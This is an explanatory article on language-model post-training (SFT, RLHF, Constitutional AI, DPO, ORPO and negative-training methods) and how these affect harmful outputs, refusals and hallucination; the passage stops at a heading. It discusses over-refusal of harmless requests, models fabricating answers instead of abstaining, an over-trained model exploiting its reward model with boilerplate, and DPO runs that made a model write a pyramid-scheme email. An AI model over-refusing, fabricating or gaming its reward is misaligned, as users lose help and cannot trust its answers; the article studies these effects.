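# Post-training methods for reducing undesired outputs in language models, and their effect on hallucination

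## What does post-training change, and what counts as an undesired output?

Post-training is the training a language model receives after pretraining, the first phase, in which it learns to predict text. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. It can continue almost any piece of writing, but some of its outputs are undesired, meaning that a company would not want its product to show them to customers. Examples include instructions for a crime, racist abuse, and an invented biography of a real person. Post-training makes such outputs rarer, but it can also change how often the model states falsehoods and make it refuse harmless requests.

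### Next-token probabilities

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next, a token being a word or a piece of one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for". Their example model puts 0.44 on "all", 0.33 on "the", 0.15 on "your" and 0.08 on "that". To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again. Once "all" is in place, the probability of "the" is 0.77, so the chance of the continuation "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The same multiplication gives the probability of a response of any length:

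p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the response. The model assigns a probability to every possible response, so post-training makes an unwanted response more or less likely rather than adding or removing it entirely.

The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them and was pretrained on more than 15 trillion tokens. The model predicts each token, and the training algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable. Predicting well requires facts as well as grammar. For example, completing "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" requires a fact about Virginia Woolf. If the training text nearly always refers to professors as "he", the model learns that pattern too.

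A pretrained model is very good at continuing text but has no particular tendency to answer the user. *Lecture 1* of Lambert's course on post-training compares a base model and a post-trained one given the same opening, "The president of the United States in 2006 was". Both models named George W. Bush, but the base version of Llama 3.1 405B went on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, much as a page of political trivia might. The post-trained Tülu 3 405B answered in a full sentence, added the dates of Bush's two terms and stopped. Early GPT models failed more plainly. Jurafsky and Martin report that one of them, asked to translate "The small dog" into French, responded with "The small dog crossed the road."

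### Why base models produce harmful text and fluent falsehoods

Language models can produce harmful text because they are trained to predict web text, which includes insults, fraud tips and dangerous medical advice. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), citing Gehman and colleagues in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, note that even an innocuous prompt can lead to hate speech. Developers filter the training text, but Jurafsky and Martin say that toxicity filters often flag harmless writing, such as texts in African American English, and that models trained on filtered text become worse at recognising toxicity.

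Language models copy some falsehoods from their training text, but they would produce others even if that text contained no errors. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that pretraining text isn't labeled true or false, so the model sees only examples of fluent language. With enough text, it stops making spelling errors because spelling follows patterns. A pet's birthday follows no pattern, but a model that has learned what sentences about birthdays look like will still assign probability to dates and output one.

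Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, turn this into a theorem. Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible but erroneous ones, and suppose the training data contain no errors at all. Now use the language model as a judge of validity: it passes a text if its own probability for that text exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Test the judge on a mixture, half of it texts from the training distribution and half random errors. Then

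rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × (judge's misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Every error that the judge passes has a probability above 1/|E|, so if a tenth of all errors pass, the model must generate errors at least a tenth of the time. Suppose the judge also rejects a tenth of the valid half. Then a tenth of the training distribution is below the threshold, and so is about a tenth of the model's output, give or take the mismatch δ. Valid texts can account for at most |V|/|E| of that share, and the rest is errors.

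For birthdays, |V|/|E| is tiny because each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, and the pretraining objective pushes δ towards zero. The model will therefore make up dates where no judge could tell the true date from a made-up one. In a stylised version with arbitrary facts, the error rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthdays appear once in the corpus, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. National capitals appear often, and models rarely get them wrong.

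The theorem is about base models, and it is easy to build a system that it doesn't cover. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) observe in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a program that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does a lookup table with a calculator attached. Both are very poor at predicting text, so pretraining doesn't produce them. Post-training can move a model some way toward them.

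### The usual order of post-training

Most developers begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce example responses, including refusals. Next is preference training, in which human or AI judges compare two responses to the same prompt and the model is trained to favour the one they prefer. This is done either through a reward model that predicts the judges' choices (reinforcement learning from human feedback, RLHF) or directly (direct preference optimization, DPO). *Value Drifts* (2025) explains that SFT comes first because preference training is more stable and works better on a model that has already had it. The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check of the answer, for instance to a mathematics problem, supplies the reward. *WildTrace* (2026) still describes SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the typical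 methods, but the amounts of data and computing power devoted to them have changed. By Lambert's count, InstructGPT used about 10,000 instruction examples in 2022 and Tülu 3 used about a million in 2024, and developers have since shifted more of their computing power to verifiable rewards.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared the internal workings of base models and their post-trained versions, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters. To find where a model stores a fact, they recorded its internal states on a true statement ("The city of Paris is in France."). They then copied those states, one position at a time, into a run on a matching false statement ("The city of Seattle is in France.") and measured how far each copy shifted the model's output from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". For Llama-3.1-8B, the resulting maps of where copying had an effect correlated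 at about 0.98 or higher between the base model and its post-trained versions on all seven sets of statements. The internal pattern that separates true statements from false ones also stayed much the same after post-training, but the pattern behind refusals changed.

That fits a common view that post-training leaves a model's stored facts alone and changes what the model does with them. However, when Du and colleagues transplanted internal states from the base model into the post-trained one, they nearly always worked, while transplants in the other direction often failed, so post-training had also added something new. The experiments used simple statements about cities, numbers and Spanish vocabulary in small models, so the results may not carry over to obscure biographies in large ones.

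### Names for the outcomes

An undesired output is a response that violates the developer's policy or goes against the user's interests. A model that answers a question about embezzlement by explaining how to fake expense reports violates almost any developer's policy. A model that gives the wrong drug dose may not break any rule about forbidden topics, but it fails the user badly. Context also matters, since a false statement that would be an error in an encyclopedia entry may be appropriate in a short story.

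A hallucination is a stated claim that is false, or that a supplied source does not support. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) calls false claims failures of factuality and unsupported claims failures of faithfulness. To illustrate unfaithfulness, *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a hypothetical article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary saying the regulator rejected the vaccine contradicts the article. A summary adding that China began testing a COVID-19 vaccine goes beyond the article, even if that is true. When the user supplies no source, a claim can only be judged against facts about the world, so a wrong birthday is a hallucination because it is false.

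Researchers define hallucination differently. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) recounts that work on summarisation counts even a true sentence as a hallucination if the document doesn't support it. *HalluLens* (2025) checks claims against the input and the training data instead of the world, so it doesn't count an answer that is merely out of date. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) use the word only for false or misleading output from a model that has access to the correct facts, which would exclude a made-up birthday for someone the training data never mention. Readers therefore need to know which definition a study used to interpret its hallucination rate.

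Abstention means declining to answer because the model lacks the knowledge or the question has no answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different wrong dates, when it could have abstained by answering "I don't know."

In a safety refusal, the model declines a request because fulfilling it would be harmful or against policy. Jurafsky and Martin show a training example in which the response to a question about how to obtain someone's social security number is a refusal, because obtaining it without consent is illegal.

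Over-refusal is declining a harmless request, or a question that the model could have answered correctly. Lambert's example of a harmless request is "how to kill a linux process", where "kill" is the ordinary word for stopping a program. Declining it misjudges the harm in the request. The other kind of over-refusal misjudges the model's knowledge boundary, the line between facts it can reliably recall and facts it cannot. For example, in a well-known set of preference data, one response to "What is malaria?" is "I don't know what malaria is." The judges preferred the other response.

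Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecast a 70% chance. A model can be well calibrated and still usually give wrong answers. For example, a model that assigns equal probability to all 365 possible dates for a stranger's birthday is well calibrated, but if it has to name a date, it will be wrong 364 times in 365.

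### Two tables and a possible trade-off

For requests that might do harm, four outcomes are possible:

| | The model answers | The model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Harmful output | Safety refusal |
| Harmless request | Ordinary help | Over-refusal |

Answers to factual questions need to be divided differently, because an answer to a harmless question can still be false. The percentages below are OpenAI's 2025 figures for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions.

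| Outcome | Example: "What is Adam Kalai's birthday?" | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | The true date | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | "3 July" | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | "I don't know" | 52% | 1% |

o4-mini's accuracy was two points higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini's, but it was wrong almost three times as often. Among the questions each model attempted, gpt-5-thinking-mini was right about 46% of the time and o4-mini about 24%. The models differ in far more than their willingness to abstain, so the gap can't be attributed to any one training choice. It is also unclear how many of the 52% of questions that gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer it could have got right. Measuring that would require a separate test of what the model can recall.

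A model that refuses everything always falls in the right-hand column of the first table and the bottom row of the second. It is never harmful or wrong, but nobody would use it. A model that always answers never over-refuses, but it helps with the embezzlement and has to guess on every question beyond its knowledge. The outcomes in the two tables also affect each other. Mahmoud and colleagues note that many real prompts contain sensitive words but have an innocent purpose, and a safety refusal there can suppress an accurate answer that the model was able to give.

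Gains in safety or honesty need not reduce helpfulness. Simply making a model quicker to refuse reduces harmful outputs but increases over-refusals, whereas making it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones can reduce both. Similarly, a model that abstains more often across the board loses correct answers along with wrong ones, while a model that better recognizes what it knows loses mostly wrong ones.

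Whether training faces this trade-off in practice may depend on how strongly it changes the model. Mahmoud and colleagues altered the internal activity of a post-trained Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters while it ran, steering it away from false answers. Moderate steering raised its score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, from 14.4 to 15.6, and the share of harmful requests that got past its refusals on one benchmark rose from 0.8% to 2.2%. The strongest steering raised the score to 26.1 and that share to 74.8%. The experiment tested steering on only one small model, and training might behave differently.

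## How do demonstrations and preferences make unwanted answers less likely?

Supervised fine-tuning uses demonstrations of good answers, while RLHF and DPO use comparisons between answers. All three adjust the probabilities p(y | x), but only training on comparisons directly penalizes bad answers.

### Supervised fine-tuning

SFT continues the next-token training of pretraining on a far smaller set of prompts with good responses. To make a model safer, developers add harmful requests paired with refusals. Jurafsky and Martin describe how Bianchi and colleagues took harmful questions from existing datasets and had a language model paraphrase them ("Give me a list of ways to embezzle money") and write safe answers. The researchers checked these answers by hand. Adding 500 of these examples to a large instruction set was enough to make models substantially less harmful.

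The quantity that training minimises, the loss, is the cross-entropy:

L_SFT = −log p(y | x) = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)]

All logarithms here are natural. If the model gives a token of the example response a probability of 0.1, that token adds 2.3 to the loss, compared with 0.1 for a token given a probability of 0.9. The training algorithm calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss, then moves the parameters in the direction that lowers it.

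This formula includes no bad answers. Suppose that a model, asked about embezzlement, opens with "Sure" with probability 0.6, "Sorry" with 0.2 and "I" with 0.1, and that the example refusal begins "I can't fulfill that request". For the first word, the loss depends only on the probability of "I". Probabilities sum to one, so raising "I" lowers the other openings as a group. The softmax, the formula that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities, makes the downward push on each of them proportional to its current probability, so "Sure" is pushed down three times as hard as "Sorry". This is a good outcome only because "Sure" was the likelier opening. If "Sorry" had been at 0.6, the same example would have pushed hardest against a good refusal.

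The model also uses the same parameters for every response, so training on one answer can raise the probability of similar ones, including bad ones. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) trained OPT-350M, a small open model, on only the preferred responses in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human judgements on pairs of answers. The rejected responses also became more probable, sometimes more probable than the preferred ones, because the model had learned to write like an assistant in a dialogue and the rejected responses are written that way too.

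Razin (2025), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, a talk on preference training, points out that good demonstrations are expensive to obtain and that it is hard to express what people prefer through a single correct label. People often find it easier to compare two finished answers than to write one.

### RLHF

For RLHF, the developer samples two or more answers to each prompt from the SFT model, and annotators choose between them. For InstructGPT, annotators ranked four answers at a time, which gives six pairs per prompt. In one HH-RLHF pair about garlic as a cold remedy, the preferred answer is that garlic can help but "may make you stink", while the rejected one is that garlic is possibly one of the best natural antibiotics. Annotators can choose between answers without knowing how to write a better one, which makes the data cheap to collect but also means they can prefer a false answer without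 noticing.

A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. Developers usually start from an existing language model and replace its last layer, which scores tokens, with one that outputs a single number r(x, y) for a whole answer. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, converts two such scores into a probability that a judge prefers answer y_w (the winner) to answer y_l (the loser):

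P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The reward model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the judge's actual choice:

L_R = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

If the reward model scores the winner at 2 and the loser at 1, it predicts the judge's choice with a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the probability falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. Both values depend only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to every score for a given prompt would not change them.

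Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard objective as

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

Here π_θ is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy of the model after SFT (the reference model), and E is an average over prompts and the answers π_θ generates. The KL divergence is the average of log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over those same answers. In practice, training subtracts β times that log ratio from each answer's reward. If an answer has become 20 times as probable as it was under the reference model, its log ratio is about 3, so with β = 0.1 its reward drops by 0.3.

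Choosing a token is a discrete step, so developers cannot simply differentiate the reward of a sampled answer with respect to the model's parameters. Instead, they have typically used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that makes answers more probable when they score better than expected and less probable when they score worse. If the model samples a guide to embezzlement and the reward model gives it a low score, PPO makes the guide less likely. Unlike SFT, RLHF therefore directly lowers the probability of bad answers, provided that the model samples them during training and the reward model gives them low scores.

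The KL penalty is needed largely because the reward model is unreliable on text unlike its training data. The reward model was trained on answers from the SFT model, so if the language model drifts far enough from the SFT model, it can produce odd text that gets a high score for no good reason. The penalty also preserves variety, since without it the model would maximize reward by always producing the single highest-scoring answer. Jurafsky and Martin add that a model trained on reward alone would typically forget what it learned in pretraining, because the preference data are so small by comparison. But the penalty discourages every departure from the reference model, so if that model often complied with harmful requests, a large β would help preserve that behavior.

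### Constitutional AI

A language model can also make the comparisons used in RLHF. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a model make the comparisons about harm, guided by a short list of written principles, but kept human labels for helpfulness.

Bai and colleagues began with a supervised stage. They gave harmful requests to a model trained only to be helpful, which usually complied. They then prompted the model to say what was harmful about its response, and prompted it again to rewrite the response based on that critique. In one example, the model first recommended an app for getting into a neighbour's wifi, then revised its answer to call this an invasion of privacy and advise against it. They repeated the process four times per request, each time drawing one of 16 principles at random, and then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions together with ordinary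 helpful answers. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally less harmful. For their largest model, asking for a rewrite without a critique worked about as well.

For the reinforcement-learning stage, the fine-tuned model generated two answers to each harmful request. Bai and colleagues gave both to a separate feedback model as options A and B of a multiple-choice question. One principle was to pick what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The probabilities the feedback model assigned to A and B became the training label, so the label reflected how close the choice was. Bai and colleagues combined 182,831 of these AI comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture and ran reinforcement learning as usual.

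In tests with 8,135 comparisons on harmlessness, crowdworkers rated the resulting models as significantly more harmless than models trained with human harmlessness labels. Bai and colleagues also found that the new models were "virtually never evasive" and explained their objections, whereas Anthropic's earlier assistant often gave canned replies such as "I can't answer that". The comparison somewhat favoured the new method. Workers in these tests were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, while the rival model was trained on older judgements in which workers picked the more harmless answer and so rewarded evasion. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better instructions rather than from replacing people with an AI.

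Training for too long made the model harsh with people who made harmful requests, or led it to add boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to them. The reward model presumably scored such phrases highly wherever they appeared. Rewriting the principles to discourage accusatory answers seemed to help. This was easier than changing what annotators look for, which would have required new human labels, but people still had to write the principles and the worked examples for the prompts.

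### Deriving DPO from the same objective

Direct preference optimization leaves out both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues begin with the RLHF objective and ask which model would maximise it for a given reward r. The answer has an exact form:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over every possible answer y, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this is the maximum, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

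r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Substituting this into the RLHF objective for one prompt gives β log Z(x) − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on the model being trained, and the KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π_θ equals π*.

The formula is useless for direct calculation because nobody can sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and the term β log Z(x) is the same in both, so it cancels. Putting the model in training in place of π* leaves a loss that needs nothing except the probabilities of the two answers under two models:

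L_DPO = −log σ( β log(π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) )

Each log ratio, multiplied by β, acts as an implicit reward. At the start of training the two models are identical, so both log ratios are zero, the preference probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69.

Now suppose that β is 0.1 and that training has moved the log ratio to +2 for the preferred answer and −3 for the rejected one. The preferred answer is then about 7.4 times as probable as under the reference model, and the rejected one about a twentieth as probable. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, and their difference, the scaled margin, is 0.5. The preference probability is σ(0.5), or about 0.62, and the loss is −log 0.62, or about 0.47. These large changes in the model reduce the loss only modestly. β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1, and at 0.01 the same two log ratios would give a preference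 probability of only 0.51, so training would keep pushing the model toward much larger changes.

Each training step follows the gradient of this loss, which pushes the log probability of y_w up and that of y_l down with equal strength, scaled by β and by a weight. The weight is the probability that the implicit rewards assign to the wrong choice, which is 0.5 at the start and 0.38 in the example, so pairs that the model still ranks wrongly count for more. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weight could make the model degenerate. Because the loss never reaches zero, longer training keeps widening the margin. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) connects this widening with confident wrong answers.

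DPO is also much simpler to run than PPO. It needs two language models in memory instead of four, according to Jurafsky and Martin, and training doesn't need to pause to generate new answers. Huang and colleagues write that DPO and its variants, together with verifiable rewards, have largely replaced PPO-based RLHF.

The derivation shows that DPO and RLHF share the same ideal solution, but they may still behave differently on real data. The optimal model assigns a probability to every possible answer, whereas the training set typically has two answers per prompt, and the DPO loss has no term for the others. RLHF at least scores the answers the model generates during training.

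### Combining the two losses in ORPO

DPO normally follows a separate round of SFT. Hong and colleagues proposed doing both at once with odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which adds a penalty for the rejected answer to the ordinary supervised loss:

L_ORPO = L_SFT + λ · L_OR, where L_OR = −log σ( log(odds(y_w | x) / odds(y_l | x)) )

The odds of an answer are P/(1 − P), where P is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. ORPO compares the two answers with each other, without using an earlier version of the model as a reference.

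If P is 0.5 for the preferred answer and 0.4 for the rejected one, the odds are 1 and 0.67, the odds ratio is 1.5 and L_OR is about 0.51. For the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral, Hong and colleagues set λ to 0.1, so the penalty adds about 0.05 to the loss, compared with 0.69 per token from the supervised term. They chose a small weight because they thought SFT teaches most of the desired behavior and needs only a mild correction against the rejected style.

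### How DPO can lower both probabilities

The DPO loss depends only on the margin between two log ratios. In the worked example, the ratios +2 and −3 gave a scaled margin of 0.5. Ratios of −5 and −10 give the same margin and loss, but the preferred answer is then about 150 times less probable than before training. Any probability the two answers lose goes to other answers, which do not appear in the loss.

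*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred answer's probability. The displacement is benign if the probability moves to answers that are just as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. Other researchers had already noticed the fall, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven works that report it.

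A training step meant to make the preferred answer more likely can make it less likely because of how a model scores tokens. At each position the model computes a list of numbers, called the hidden state, and every token in its vocabulary has a list of its own. A token's raw score is the inner product of the two lists, found by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. Training on a pair of answers pushes the hidden state towards the preferred token's list minus the rejected token's list. If the two tokens are similar, the subtraction removes most of what they share, including their meaning.

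A made-up example with three tokens shows the effect. Each token has two numbers, the first for negation and the second for how ordinary the word is as a reply. In the training pair, "No" is the preferred answer and "Never" is the rejected one. Subtracting the numbers for "Never" from those for "No" gives (0, 1), and training moves the hidden state three units in that direction.

| Token | List | Change in raw score | Probability before | Probability after |
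|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (3, 1) | +3 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Never | (3, 0) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Yes | (−3, 2) | +6 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

"No" has become more likely relative to "Never", which lowers the loss, but "Yes" has become more likely than "No". The sketch leaves out the changes that training also makes to the tokens' own lists.

Razin and colleagues saw this in three small language models, which they trained with DPO on one prompt at a time. Each prompt asked whether the model would agree with a statement, for example that doing bad things is sometimes necessary for important goals, and each answer was one token. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped at one point from 0.85 to 0.01, on average over ten prompts. After five training steps, "Yes" was among the tokens that had gained the most probability in all eight runs where the loss fell steadily,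 rising by 0.40 on average. By step 25, though, most of the probability had moved to a lower-case "no" with a space in front, which is harmless. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but other spellings of "yes" replaced it. So displacement can be severe without reversing the answer's meaning, and a reversal can be temporary. Because each run used only one prompt and one-token answers, the experiments also ruled out some earlier explanations, such as long answers or conflicting training examples.

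For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let S_w be the sum of the hidden states along the preferred answer and S_l the sum along the rejected one:

CHES = ⟨S_w, S_l⟩ − ‖S_w‖²

The first term is the inner product of the two sums, and the second is the squared length of S_w. A higher score means that the particular model represents the two answers more similarly. The score was tested by training models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a set of comparisons labelled by GPT-4. The higher a group's score, the more the probability of its preferred answers fell, while in the lowest-scoring groups it rose. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, which earlier work had suggested as a predictor, did not predict the fall.

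### Training on refusals that reduced refusal

The same mechanism can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues tried to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse more harmful requests, though both already refused most of them. For each unsafe request in a benchmark called SORRY-Bench, the model generated two answers, and a judge model labelled each as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred over non-refusals, and a reward model chose between answers of the same kind. They then ran DPO on 85% of the requests and kept the rest for testing.

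Because the models were already fairly safe, both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the requests. After training, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on the test requests. One request asked for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. Llama at first declined twice in nearly the same words, but after being trained to prefer one wording to the other, it wrote the email.

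This failure is striking because the training aimed only at refusal and made no attempt to keep the models helpful. Developers could easily reproduce it by accident, since the safer a model already is, the more of its sampled pairs will consist of two refusals. But the study covers two small models and one training recipe, and Razin and colleagues don't claim that DPO always fails this way. Many developers have used DPO successfully.

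To prevent the drop in refusals, they trained only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores on a version of CHES adjusted for answer length. These pairs tended to contain one refusal and one non-refusal. Refusal rates then rose instead of falling. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but refusal rates began to fall again when more were kept. Adding an SFT term to the DPO loss also prevented the drop, but filtering raised refusal rates more.

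Oddly, filtering reduced displacement but did not stop it. The preferred answers in Llama's original training set still lost about 28 units of log probability on average, compared with 48 under unfiltered DPO. With the SFT term, they gained about 29. The lost probability presumably moved to other refusals, which would make the drop harmless. A developer who watched only these probabilities would have chosen the SFT term and ended up with a model that refused less often than the filtered one.

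Researchers still disagree about the cause and the best fix. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes the problem to DPO's implicit reward, which has no constraint tying it to the answers outside the pair, and adds a term that keeps the pair's total probability steady. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) instead weakens the push against the rejected answer, depending on the pair's current probabilities. Benign displacement may be rarer in mathematics. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that only a few responses to a problem are correct, so probability that leaves a right answer can easily end up on a wrong one.

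Throwing away 95% of the data is also controversial. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues for keeping difficult pairs and training on them differently, and its method beat DPO with an added SFT term when Llama-3-8B was trained on UltraFeedback. But that test measured general response quality, so it doesn't settle whether safety training should keep pairs of near-identical refusals.

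## Where does the probability go when an unwanted answer is trained away?

Suppose a user asks a model for a private person's home address. The model gives the real address with probability 0.5, refuses with probability 0.3 and makes up an address with probability 0.2. If a developer removes the real address and rescales the other two probabilities to add up to one, the probability of a refusal rises to 0.6 and that of a made-up address doubles to 0.4, although nothing encouraged fabrication. DPO can shift probability to answers outside the training pair, and a method that only penalises an unwanted answer specifies even less about what should replace it.

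### Unlikelihood training and gradient ascent

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, wanted to stop language models from repeating themselves. When their model always picked the likeliest next token, 43% of the short word sequences it produced were repeats, against 0.5% in human text. For each token c that should not appear, they added a penalty to the usual loss:

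L_UL = −log(1 − p(c | x))

Here x is all the text before the token. The penalty falls from 0.69 when the token has a probability of 0.5 to 0.01 when it has a probability of 0.01. Gradient ascent is a cruder method that runs SFT in reverse, minimising log p(y | x) for an unwanted answer y. Because log p(y | x) has no lower limit, training keeps lowering the answer's probability however rare the answer becomes.

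This example treats each of the three answers about the address as a single token with its own raw score. Both penalties lower the score of the real address and raise each other answer's score in proportion to its current probability. At the start, they change the three scores by −0.5, +0.3 and +0.2 times the step size. The table uses a step size of 5, far larger than in real training, so that two steps show the pattern.

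| | Real address | Refusal | Made-up address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Remove and rescale | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| One step of either penalty | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| Two steps of unlikelihood | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| Two steps of gradient ascent | below 0.001 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Refusal becomes the most likely answer here only because it started out more likely than fabrication. If fabrication had started at a probability of 0.3 and refusal at 0.2, the model would make up an address 95% of the time after two steps of gradient ascent.

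In a simplified model, penalising one answer always raises the probability of the most likely remaining answer, while most of the others tend to lose probability. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect. It is stronger when the penalised answer was already unlikely, so continuing to penalise an answer the model rarely gives is especially damaging. *SPS* (2026) extends the argument from single tokens to whole responses.

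Real models share parameters between answers, which makes the outcome even harder to predict. *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training* (Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi, 2024) points out that both penalties are lowest whenever the unwanted tokens have zero probability, however the model distributes probability among the other tokens. A model that puts all its probability on one bizarre token gets the same penalty as one that spreads it sensibly. In the paper's experiments, training with either penalty alone made the model's text disfluent after a few steps. Adding an ordinary SFT term for the acceptable tokens prevents this, but it doesn't specify what should replace an unwanted token.

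### Targeted negative training

Zhang and colleagues therefore began by defining the distribution they wanted. A minimal targeted update is the distribution closest to the original among all those that give every unwanted output zero probability:

p_new = the p that minimises KL(p ‖ p_orig), subject to p(y) = 0 for every unwanted y

The solution is to delete the unwanted outputs and rescale the rest. In the address example, the 0.6/0.4 split between refusal and fabrication has a divergence of log 2, or about 0.69, from the original model. The divergence would be 1.20 if all the probability went to refusal and 1.61 if it all went to fabrication.

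The ideal result of this method is therefore the outcome in which fabrication doubles. This is predictable, and a developer who doesn't want it can also flag the made-up address. The order of the deletions doesn't affect the result, so developers can add new ones as problems turn up. But an unflagged error gains probability along with the other remaining answers, and Zhang and colleagues warn that their method could make similar bad words more common if nobody flags them.

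To train towards this target, they generate outputs from the original model and mark each bad token. One pass through a language model gives the whole probability distribution at every position, so they can calculate the target exactly. Where a token is marked, the target is the original distribution with that token deleted and the rest rescaled. Everywhere else the target is the original distribution, unchanged. The loss adds up the mismatch over all positions t:

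L_TNT = E[ Σₜ D(p_new(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ p_θ(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)) ]

D is a KL divergence whose direction depends on the variant. Some variants use the plain SFT loss at unmarked positions.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a T5 model with 220 million parameters. In the hallucination task, the model summarised news articles, and an automatic rule flagged unsupported content in about 21% of its summaries. In the toxicity task, it replied to online comments, and a classifier found toxic language in 8.2% of its replies. The next table compares versions that cut unwanted outputs by at least 75%. BLEU measures word overlap with the original model's outputs, and the last two columns count obvious glitches.

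| Task and method | Unwanted outputs | BLEU | Word repeats | Stray "??" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination: original model | 21.3% | 100 | 76 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent plus SFT | 3.1% | 32.8 | 1,297 | 92 |
| Unlikelihood plus SFT | 3.4% | 50.3 | 127 | 324 |
| Targeted negative training | 3.7% | 49.2 | 99 | 67 |
| Toxicity: original model | 8.2% | 100 | 16 | 4 |
| Gradient ascent plus SFT | 1.8% | 13.6 | 287 | 136 |
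| Unlikelihood plus SFT | 1.7% | 37.1 | 23 | 1,122 |
| Targeted negative training (least toxic variant) | 1.0% | 60.2 | 21 | 3 |

The new method is clearly better for toxicity. For hallucination, it stayed no closer to the original model than unlikelihood training did, and its advantage was fewer glitches. With a larger, billion-parameter model, it struggled to cut hallucination by more than half, possibly because developers can list offensive words more easily than false statements, since a name that is wrong in one summary can be right in another. The method also needs labels on individual tokens and a second copy of the model in memory during training.

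### Unlearning hazardous or private knowledge

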